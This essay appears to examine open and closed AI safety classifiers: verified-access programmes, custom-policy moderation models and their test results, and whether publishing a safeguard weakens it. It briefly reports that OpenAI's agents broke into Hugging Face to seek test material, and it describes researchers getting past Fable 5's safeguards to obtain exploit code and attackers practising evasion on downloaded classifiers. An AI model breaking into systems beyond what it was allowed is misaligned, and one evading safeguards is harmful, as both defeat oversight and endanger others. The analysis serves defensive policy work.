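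The threshold formula for removing posts explains the decision. Suppose a provider thinks that helping an attacker is 99 times as bad as refusing a defender. It should then block any request with more than a 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, chance of coming from an attacker. If two in every 100 people who submit attack records are attackers, and the filter has no information besides the records, the provider does the least harm by its own weighting if it blocks everyone. Blocking everyone refuses 98 defenders, while letting everyone through helps two attackers, which is as bad as refusing 2 × 99, or 198, defenders.

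Now suppose the provider checks who its users are, and only one in 1,000 of those it approves is an attacker. That is below the 1% limit, so if the provider weighs the harms as before, it should let approved users submit the same records. The numbers are invented, but this is the reasoning behind the main remedy that closed developers offer.

The provider also sets the formula's value for how bad it is to refuse a defender. The customer cannot change that value, even when it is the defender and suffers most of the harm. Hugging Face might have weighed an unanswered request during an attack far more heavily than its suppliers did.

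### Access for verified defenders

OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, saying it wanted to make defensive work easier while still preventing data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing. It later expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It added Hugging Face after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

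The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers the sort of work Hugging Face needed to do, including incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red covers more advanced work, such as authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, with three levels.

| Programme | Who can apply | Time to a decision | Main limits |
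|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | No published target | The newest models generally keep their standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | No published target | Individuals cannot apply, though a few have access as exceptions |
| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations and individuals | Anthropic aims for seven business days | Individuals can get only the level called Defense Access |

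OpenAI says approval is not automatic, even for paying customers. Once an organisation is approved, its administrator still has to turn on access for particular staff or projects. Daybreak Blue alone reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, which requires Daybreak Red. Approved organisations can't build the access into products for their own customers, so a small firm does not gain access by buying protection from an approved security company.

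Anthropic's approval process can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter considers the original block correct, because the system had no information about the researcher at that point. It also suggests that early applicants succeeded by pointing to published work and a connection to a particular organisation. If so, the process favours established professionals over students, newcomers and volunteer software maintainers.

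How people reach a model can matter too. In a support thread titled *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked how to apply and learned that the programme was open to Cursor's enterprise customers but not to people on individual plans. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from storing their data. Anthropic later let them set up a separate workspace with storage turned on. That works for many companies, but a team investigating a break-in may be handling stolen passwords and have good reason not to let another company keep a copy.

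Anthropic has also lengthened its target for a decision, from two business days in an earlier version of its guidance to seven in a later one. Under the later target, a team that applied on Monday 13 July, the day the break-in at Hugging Face ended, might have waited until 22 July, six days after Hugging Face published its findings. Verification therefore mainly helps people who apply before they need it, much as a local model mainly helps people who have already set it up.

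Anthropic says that everyone can use its general models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. But users can't always tell which requests are restricted. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into the new restrictions after asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool.

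### When a government cuts off access

Even an approved user can lose access to a hosted model for reasons the company doesn't control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence and had fewer safeguards.

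On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and cited national security without giving details. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

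The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. This suggests the suspension did little to keep the ability from attackers, though Anthropic had an interest in showing that.

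On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

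Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter, a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers had no say in the change, as with Perspective's updates, although this time the company announced it and explained the drawback.

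Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the US government on rules for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on the news agencies AFP, Reuters and dpa. Lutnick wrote that his department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

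Users could still reach Anthropic's other models, so for most of them the order meant using a weaker model for less than three weeks. The partners who relied on Mythos 5 for defence had more to lose. An organisation running a model on its own machines would have kept it, because the developer could not have turned it off. A government facing a truly dangerous model would want the developer to have that ability. Anthropic called this order a misunderstanding. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to require a transparent process based on technical evidence.

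## How do open safety tools let each community set its own rules?

Perspective's users had to accept Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and they will lose the tool at the end of 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids both problems because its users write the definition themselves and can keep a copy of the model. It is a bring-your-own-policy classifier, meaning it receives a written policy with each text and judges the text by that policy.

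### From a policy to a label

OpenAI designed the model for a cycle that begins and ends with the developer:

1. The developer gives the model a policy and a text to judge, such as a forum post or a chatbot's answer.
2. The model works through the policy in writing and considers which rules apply.
3. It returns a label, with a short explanation if the policy asks for one.
4. The developer's software acts on the label. It might delete the post, send it to a moderator or do nothing.
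5. If the labels look wrong, the developer reads the model's reasoning, revises the policy and tries again.

OpenAI's user guide, which ROOST helped to write, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and borderline examples. It also advises policy writers to avoid vague words such as "usually" and to specify which rule wins when two conflict. The model can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, works best.

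A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of examples labelled under a policy, not on the policy itself, so a new rule means new training. OpenAI first developed the newer approach for its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It trained a model to reason from the wording of a policy to a label, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. OpenAI can now change a policy in a live product faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches new models under strict policies, then adjusts those policies as it learns more about the risks.

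### One post under two policies

Suppose someone writes, "Lost everything again last night. Don't stop now. Go straight back in and win it back." The post could appear on a gaming forum or in a support group for people who have given up gambling. Each site has a short policy.

| | Gaming forum | Gambling support group |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules (1) | Offering or requesting ways to cheat | Urging anyone to gamble, including to recover losses |
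| Allowed (0) | Complaints about losing, and advice to keep playing | Members' accounts of their own urges and relapses |
| Correct label | 0 | 1 |
| Reason | The post encourages persistence and mentions no cheat | The post urges readers to gamble to recover losses |

The labels differ because the two policies cover different things. The bereavement forum and the children's game could share one classifier and set separate thresholds, since both needed a score for how likely a post was to be harmful. Separate thresholds can't help here, because a score for cheating doesn't measure whether someone is encouraging gambling.

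Suppose a member of the support group writes, "I told myself to go straight back in and win it back, and I lost the rent." If the model flags this too, the moderator can read its reasoning, see that it treated a confession as advice, and add the post to the policy as an example of what to allow. The moderator can test the revised policy on old posts the same afternoon.

### OpenAI's test results

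OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, Safety Reasoner, and the gpt-oss models OpenAI built them from. The numbers in the names are approximate sizes in billions of parameters. In the first test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The other two columns give F1 scores on public datasets.

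| Model | Correct under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of six policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. By the same arithmetic, a score of 46.3% would mean about 88% accuracy on each policy if there were six, but only 77% if there were three. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can use the scores to rank the models but not to work out how often a model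 misapplies a single policy.

The extra training raised the larger model's strict score by about 14 points and the smaller one's by about 12. The smaller model leads GPT-5 by only 0.4 points on the strict test and trails it on ToxicChat, though coming so close is impressive for a model of its size. At least two of the three tests used OpenAI's own policies or an adaptation of them, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model follows rules that people outside OpenAI write.

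OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than the model, especially on complex risks. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. A moderator can use the reasoning to find a badly worded rule, but shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the model chose a label.

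The report is of little help to communities that don't use English. OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages, but only on general exam questions, which it notes do not directly measure classification. Even on those questions, the larger model's best score was 85.3% in Spanish but 60.2% in Yoruba.

### Does the model apply the rules it receives?

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne independently tested gpt-oss-safeguard on policies much longer than OpenAI recommends. They used 1,000 user-chatbot conversations and wrote three policies for each with the help of AI models. The first policy contained separate rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules in invented terms that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the rules that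 a conversation broke.

| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 separate rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| About 33 rules in invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

This test is severe because the average conversation broke five to seven rules and a single mistake counted as failure. A forum with five plain rules faces much less risk of error. But real policies contain exceptions, and gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the whole answer right when they appeared. Checking each rule separately, along with the relevant parts of the policy, solved much of this problem, but a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 runs for every conversation.

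Zhang and colleagues also found that models react to suspicious phrases regardless of who is speaking or whether the speaker approves. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as a chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. A model that made this mistake would flag the gambler's confession.

A worse failure would be for a classifier to ignore the community's policy and apply ideas of harm it learned in training. *LPG* (2026) reports a test for this. The researchers took conversations that broke a policy, deleted only the broken rule, and ran the models again. The correct answer was now "safe", but DynaGuard-8B, a specialised classifier that accepts custom policies, switched to it only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, switched 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. The experiment didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, so that model's makers and users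 would do well to repeat the test on it.

Even a model that follows the policy has to interpret it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared two open models given the same rules from the social network Bluesky. Their labels usually matched, but Google's Gemma 4 often labelled adult content "sexual" where Qwen 3.5 labelled it "porn", and it labelled some posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. Two of the researchers reviewed the posts on which the models differed, and often disagreed about which model was right. A community that switches models may therefore change its rules in practice without editing the text.

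### Other classifiers that accept custom policies

OpenAI's model soon had smaller competitors. Zentropi, a company that makes content-labelling tools, released a model with 9 billion parameters. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it equals or beats the accuracy of leading models in seven areas of harm at 1% of their size. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety accepts either a free-form policy or a custom list of harm categories.

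Mistral's Shieldstral, which came out in August 2026, takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" It writes no reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain that the model computes a strength for each of the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

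The team, whose core contributors included Giada Pistilli, paired the same text with different questions so that the model would learn to base its answer on the question. For example, a message urging someone to burn down a house gets a "yes" when the question is whether it encourages violence and a "no" when the question is about a related harm it doesn't contain.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | What the user supplies | What comes back |
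|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21 or 117 billion | Written policy | Label and reasoning |
| CoPE | Zentropi | 9 billion | Written policy | Label |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Nvidia | 4 billion | Policy or list of categories | Label, with optional reasoning |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Yes-or-no question | Score from 0 to 1 |

On Calvi and colleagues' test of unfamiliar harm categories, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 94.1% and Shieldstral had 91.3%. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning raised the score of Nvidia's model from 0.72 to 0.83 under a game's policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under a film-related policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a small model that can determine which policies need reasoning.

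Scores on artificial tests can overstate how well these tools work on real websites. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under the network's policy. Given that policy, Shieldstral flagged 34% of the posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. A general model from Mistral flagged fewer than 10%, and 22% of its flags were correct.

General models did better still when the researchers gave them detailed rules. Bluesky's own moderation system caught 12% of the unsafe posts and wrongly flagged none, for an F1 score of 0.22. Gemma 4 scored 0.52, and Google's closed Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60. The exact scores are uncertain because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts and the researchers labelled them without Bluesky's private instructions to its moderators. But the ranking suggests that a small community may not need a specialised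 safety model and could instead give its rules to a good general model that it can run itself.

### What can a small platform afford?

OpenAI's highest figure for safety reasoning is 16% of total computing. A chatbot company that matched it would spend about 19 cents on safety reasoning for every dollar it spent on other computing, while a volunteer-run forum may have no AI budget.

Many small organisations can afford the hardware. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model runs on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, TechInformed reports, and so does Shieldstral, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The larger OpenAI model needs an H100, a far more expensive data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says the company offers no hosted version of Shieldstral, so every user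 has to run it or find someone who will.

Running costs depend on how much text a model has to process. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Gemma 4 checked about 49 posts with images per minute against the full Bluesky policy. At that rate, a forum with 10,000 such posts a day could check them all in under three and a half hours. Bluesky, with roughly 3.7 million posts a day during the study, would need more than fifty copies of the same setup. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for 4,000 posts, or about $120 a day for the forum.

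Each decision takes more compute when the model reasons at greater length. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting and 146 at its lowest. With the threshold set to flag no more than 5% of safe requests, the model caught 66% of harmful requests at the high setting but only 41% at the low one, though a difference in software may explain part of the gap.

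Iris Content Guard illustrates OpenAI's warning about trained classifiers. The AI company Reflection built it to apply one fixed policy with 14 categories of harm, and it scores each one without taking a policy as input or generating text.

| | Iris Content Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on users' requests | 88.8% | 76.5% |
| F1 on chatbots' answers | 89.0% | 67.9% |
| Harmful answers caught when flagging at most 5% of safe ones | 93.2% | 35.4% |
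| Relative computing per item | 1 | 3 |

The last accuracy figure matters to sites that want to set their own thresholds. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1 even when they are wrong, so raising the threshold removes many correct flags along with the mistaken ones. The comparison favours Iris because Reflection designed the test and trained Iris on the same policy. All the texts were in English. Still, a community whose rules happen to match a ready-made policy could get better results for less money by giving up the freedom to rewrite it. An open classifier isn't necessarily easy to adapt. Anyone can download Iris's weights, but adding a new rule would mean retraining it.

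Another independent comparison had similar results. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught more harmful chatbot answers than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in ten of eleven categories. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught more than OpenAI's hosted moderation service in nine, and it caught 94% of privacy violations, compared with the service's 46%. These figures don't measure how many harmless answers each system flagged.

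A small site can save money by following OpenAI's practice of using a cheap classifier to choose which posts the reasoning model examines. If the classifier forwards one post in 20, the reasoning model examines only 500 posts a day for the forum with 10,000 daily posts. This works well for common harms but badly for unusual rules, because an off-the-shelf classifier may not forward a post like "go straight back in and win it back" to the model that applies the group's policy.

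### Tools and people around the model

A label has no effect until other software acts on it. ROOST offers Osprey, an open-source system that checks events on a platform against rules and triggers a response. A site can use Osprey for simple cases, such as a banned link, and have it call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones. Osprey then records which rule called the model, the policy category the model returned and its explanation, so moderators can review them if a user appeals.

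ROOST also started the ROOST Model Community, where people who use open models for safety exchange policies and test results with the models' makers. On 8 December 2025 it held a hackathon in San Francisco with OpenAI and Hugging Face. ROOST reports that the 75 participants came from companies, universities and non-profits. One team tested policies in languages other than English for humanitarian work, and another built an assistant for handling appeals. A third ran gpt-oss-safeguard on controversial statements without any policy to identify the model's default preferences.

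These projects show that outsiders can examine and adapt the model in ways its maker didn't plan. But they are prototypes from a one-day hackathon, and ROOST published no figures on how many people went on to use them. By then, people were downloading gpt-oss-safeguard about 40,000 times a month. A ready-made filter for sexual images had 90.5 million monthly downloads on the same site, over 2,000 times as many. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same file repeatedly. Still, the gap suggests that most developers prefer a filter that works immediately to one they can instruct.

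### An open tool and unpublished rules

In their post for Hugging Face, Pistilli and Kaffee objected that OpenAI had released the tool but not the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. That was broadly true, although the user guide included a sample spam policy and OpenAI had published a set of labelled moderation examples in 2022.

The missing policies are a bigger problem for a community that doesn't know where to start than for one that wants to write its own rules. OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn general aims, such as protecting teenagers, into precise rules. Its six teen-safety policies, released in March 2026, partly address this problem. They cover violence, dangerous challenges, sexual content, harmful body ideals, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Developers can give them directly to gpt-oss-safeguard or another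 reasoning model, and can suggest changes through ROOST's community.

Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, helped OpenAI decide what the policies should cover and how to treat borderline cases. Everyone.ai then wrote its own policy on chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much or to shut other people out. This is close to Pistilli and Kaffee's call for safeguards that communities develop and share, and for tests that include harm to relationships.

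Outsiders can't learn how OpenAI moderates ChatGPT from the teen policies. They would need its internal policies, and OpenAI hasn't explained in either announcement why it keeps those private. Publishing them might help people evade them, an objection that also applies to publishing the classifier.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to agree with its chosen experts, and gpt-oss-safeguard uses the same approach. When a community's policy is silent or ambiguous, the model may fall back on judgments it learned from experts the community doesn't know. OpenAI has not published the training examples. Publishing them along with the experts' instructions would let users look for these tendencies directly, instead of by trial and error, as the hackathon team tried to do.

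### Who does the expensive work?

OpenAI's release supports part of the case against proprietary safety. A support group can now enforce a rule that no central team would have thought to write, without sending its members' messages to another company. OpenAI can't take the model back, so the group won't face a shutdown like Perspective's. ROOST emphasizes this in its launch statement, calling the model a permanent shared resource.

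But the group could not have built the model. OpenAI supplied the gpt-oss models and the training, and spent months preparing the release with ROOST. Mistral used about 54 million training examples for Shieldstral, the smallest of these models. Zentropi shows that a lesser-known company can produce a policy-following classifier, and GovTech did well with a local one, but neither is much like a volunteer forum. In practice, companies and governments build these tools, and communities decide how to use them.

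Writing your own policy doesn't require an open model either. GPT-5 nearly matched gpt-oss-safeguard on OpenAI's strict test, and Gemini 3.5 beat every open model on the random Bluesky posts. A closed provider could sell the same flexibility as a service, and the customer would have no hardware to manage.

OpenAI also kept its better tool, Safety Reasoner, proprietary. It scored 52.2% on the strict test, six percentage points above the best model OpenAI released openly. Users can adapt the open version, but unless they can pay for training on OpenAI's scale, they depend on OpenAI or one of its competitors for a better one.

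## Does publishing a safeguard make it weaker?

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard openly but kept its internal policies and its stronger tool, Safety Reasoner, private. Companies usually defend this kind of secrecy by arguing that people who can study a safeguard can find ways around it. A classifier that only labels text can't write malware or plan an attack, so evasion is the main danger in publishing one, as it is with written policies and test results. Advocates of openness reply that a sound safeguard still works after it is published.

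### Kerckhoffs and the key

The case for publishing safeguards draws on cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La Cryptographie Militaire* that an army should assume the enemy already knows how its cipher works. Security then depends on the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver can change. Pistilli applies the idea to AI in *Preserving Agency*, her post on paternalism, though she doesn't name Kerckhoffs.

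The principle lets one small part of a system stay secret, but it is hard to say what that part would be in a safety classifier. A 128-bit cipher key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, and anyone who suspects a leak can replace it in seconds. A classifier's weights are its whole mechanism, and replacing them requires retraining, after which the new version may repeat many of the old one's mistakes. A threshold is easy to change, but a site that sets it in steps of 0.01 has only about a hundred options, most of which would make the filter useless.

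A deployed classifier constantly processes inputs from strangers, and each output reveals a little about its decision boundary. It has no equivalent of a secret key, so Kerckhoffs's principle alone can't show that publishing a classifier is safe.

### Anderson's result

In 2002, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson showed mathematically in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

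A large program starts out with many bugs, some of which cause trouble often and others very rarely. Suppose bug number i shows up eᵢ times per hour of testing on average. The chance that nobody has found it after t hours is exp(−eᵢt). If programmers fix every bug as soon as someone finds it, the program's remaining failure rate is:

E(t) = Σ eᵢ × exp(−eᵢt) ≈ K / t

The better the original code, the lower K is. After 1,000 hours, testers have found nearly all the bugs that show up every ten minutes, while a bug that shows up once in a million hours hardly matters yet. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs between these extremes. Testing for twice as long only halves the failure rate.

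Secrecy makes bugs harder to find. Anderson represents this with one slowdown factor, but it helps to separate the effect on testers, λ_T, from the effect on attackers, λ_A. The average time an attacker needs to find a flaw is then:

T = (t / K) × (λ_A / λ_T)

If secrecy slows both groups equally, the two factors cancel. An example is K = 1, with 10,000 hours of testing and a fivefold slowdown, the top of the range that Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* cites for mature software.

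| Who can see the code | What the testing is worth | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,000 hours | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 hours | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 hours |
| Neither during testing, then everyone | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

A closed company hopes that only its own testers can see the code. Anderson doubts that this advantage lasts, because tens of thousands of outside users, who can't see the code, soon do far more testing than a few dozen employees.

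The table's last row shows the risk of publishing a safeguard that people have tested only from the outside. Once it is published, attackers work five times faster against a product full of faults that better-equipped testers would have caught. The danger passes as outsiders find and report those faults, but the company has to fix many at once. Anderson accepts that avoiding this problem can be a good reason to stay closed.

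### What upsets the balance

Anderson's result assumes that a program has many independent bugs, that people find them at random and that programmers fix them immediately. He did not conclude that open and closed software are equally safe in practice.

If people find flaws without reporting them, their testing doesn't protect anyone. Suppose only a tenth of the 10,000 hours of testing leads to reports. Only those 1,000 hours make the system safer, so an attacker needs only 1,000 hours to find a flaw. Anderson thought users of open software might be more willing to report problems. But he also noted that the US government liked to hear about some flaws first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while.

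Fixes can be slow to reach users. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software only when they were reported for the eighth time, and Anderson observed in his later paper that most network attacks used flaws that already had patches. Unlike a hosted classifier, a downloaded one doesn't change until its user replaces it, and an attacker may be able to find the old version's flaws by comparing it with the new one.

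Attackers can also practise on a downloaded classifier in private. Suppose each new wording of a forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, and attempts are independent. A hosted service that bans people after five attempts gives an attacker about a 5% chance of success. Someone with a private copy can make 500 attempts unobserved, with about a 99% chance that at least one works. An attacker could also make 500 attempts on the hosted service by opening 100 accounts, but that takes more effort and leaves traces the company can investigate.

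Finally, attackers need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they have already fixed the attacker's bug is only one in 1,000.

### The record in software

Banks relied for about 20 years on obscure processors to protect the PINs that customers type into cash machines. Few outsiders examined them until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. People soon found many more, and Anderson, who was one of the researchers and so had a stake in the story, judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The case still shows how secrecy can leave a product untested rather than secure. Attempts to silence researchers can also backfire. When Citibank sought a court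 order against Anderson and two colleagues in 2003, they published their attacks just before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

Anderson also compared Windows with Linux, an open system. In the early 2000s each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have received far more testing. He inferred that Linux had better code or more effective testers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them.

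Heartbleed counts against the claim that bugs are easy to find when many people can read the code. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts a large share of web traffic, and it let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. Very few people were paid to work on OpenSSL. Anderson had warned in 2002 that security depends on the scrutiny code actually gets, not on "what it might get in theory".

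The other failure involved xz, a small file-compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its volunteer maintainer, gained the ability to publish new versions, and in early 2024 added a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. Because the project was open, the attacker could join it and Freund could investigate it without asking permission. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged releases, so volunteers who read the public code repository would have missed it. A community that maintains a shared classifier would need to guard against similar malicious contributors, who could tamper with its training examples as easily as with its code.

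François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which still favours open security tools partly because attackers will often get hold of them anyway. This reasoning fits a program that scans networks for weaknesses, which attackers and defenders both find useful. It fits a safety classifier less well, because an attacker has little reason to want one unless somebody else is relying on it.

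AI has made searching for software flaws much cheaper. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Claude Fable 5. In Anderson's example, a billion hours of automated searching would find about 63% of the million bugs, but an attacker could still find one of the rest in about 2,700 hours. Ten billion hours would leave only about 45 bugs, and an attacker would need more than 20 million hours to find one. Cheaper searching could therefore turn the defenders' hopeless position into a strong one, if they search first and somebody fixes nearly a million bugs. Attackers can use the same models, so the advantage goes to whoever fixes or exploits the flaws sooner.

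### Why a classifier is harder to repair

A programmer can usually fix a bug by changing the lines that cause it, and the program then has one bug fewer. A learned classifier instead draws a boundary through all the texts that people might write, and training it to correct one mistake can move the boundary in ways that create others. For example, Anthropic's stricter filter for Fable 5 flagged more harmless programming requests than the old one.

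People can also phrase a request in endless ways, so there will always be more classifier mistakes to find. In Anderson's formula, the failure rate keeps falling as long as testing continues, but a classifier's error rate is likely to level off. After that, additional volunteers will still find mistakes, but fixing them won't make the classifier much harder to evade. Publishing a classifier is therefore riskier than publishing ordinary software with the same number of willing testers.

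Pistilli also argues that truly malicious people already have access to sophisticated AI and can build their own harmful tools. If so, people should expect less from any filter, open or closed, but publishing a filter could still weaken it.

How much publishing a filter weakens it depends on whom it has to stop. Someone who posts an insult in anger won't download a classifier to test the wording first, so the bereavement forum would lose little by using an open one. An open filter is riskier for the children's game, because an adult who wants to contact children may be patient enough to practise getting past it.

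Anderson wanted researchers to study programs that had split into an open and a closed version. OpenAI has close to such a pair in its open gpt-oss-safeguard and closed Safety Reasoner, which were trained in similar ways. Comparing how often determined attackers get past each model, and how quickly its operators recover, would provide better evidence than any analogy with ciphers.

### Publishing some layers and not others

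A company doesn't have to make the same choice for every part of its safety system. It could divide the parts like this:

| Part | What to publish | What to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Rules, definitions and grounds for appeal | The signs that lead staff to investigate an account |
| Classifier | A general version that other people can run and adapt | The version and thresholds in live use |
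| Test results | Error rates for each language and group | The test questions and answers |
| Known attacks | The kinds of attack and how the company responded | Working examples that it has not yet fixed |

Written rules are the easiest part of a safeguard to publish. People can't follow a rule they haven't seen, and someone who reads and follows it is usually doing what the company wants. Publishing error rates is a little riskier because an abuser could also read about the racial gap in OpenAI's image classifier. But an average error rate doesn't tell anyone whether a particular image will get through, and without the figure nobody outside OpenAI could press for a better classifier.

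Test questions are worth keeping private because a model that has seen the answers can score well without being any safer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for this kind of material.

Suppose a website runs a public classifier followed by a private one. Each misses 10% of forbidden requests, and their mistakes are independent, so together they miss 1%. An attacker who studies the public classifier until they can always get past it still faces the private one, which stops 90% of their requests. Publication makes this attacker ten times as likely to succeed, but it makes no difference to people who never study the public classifier. If the two classifiers were trained on the same data, they will share many mistakes, and the private one will stop fewer of the requests that get past the public one.

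A modest version of Kerckhoffs's advice is useful here. A company should assume that its private layer will leak one day and make sure it can replace that layer quickly. Keeping the layer private also prevents outsiders from checking whether a hidden threshold treats some people unfairly.

### Letting inspectors in

AI companies have begun to address this problem by showing selected outsiders what they won't publish. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said that some information about its safety work was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it would let evaluators examine that information and publish their conclusions.

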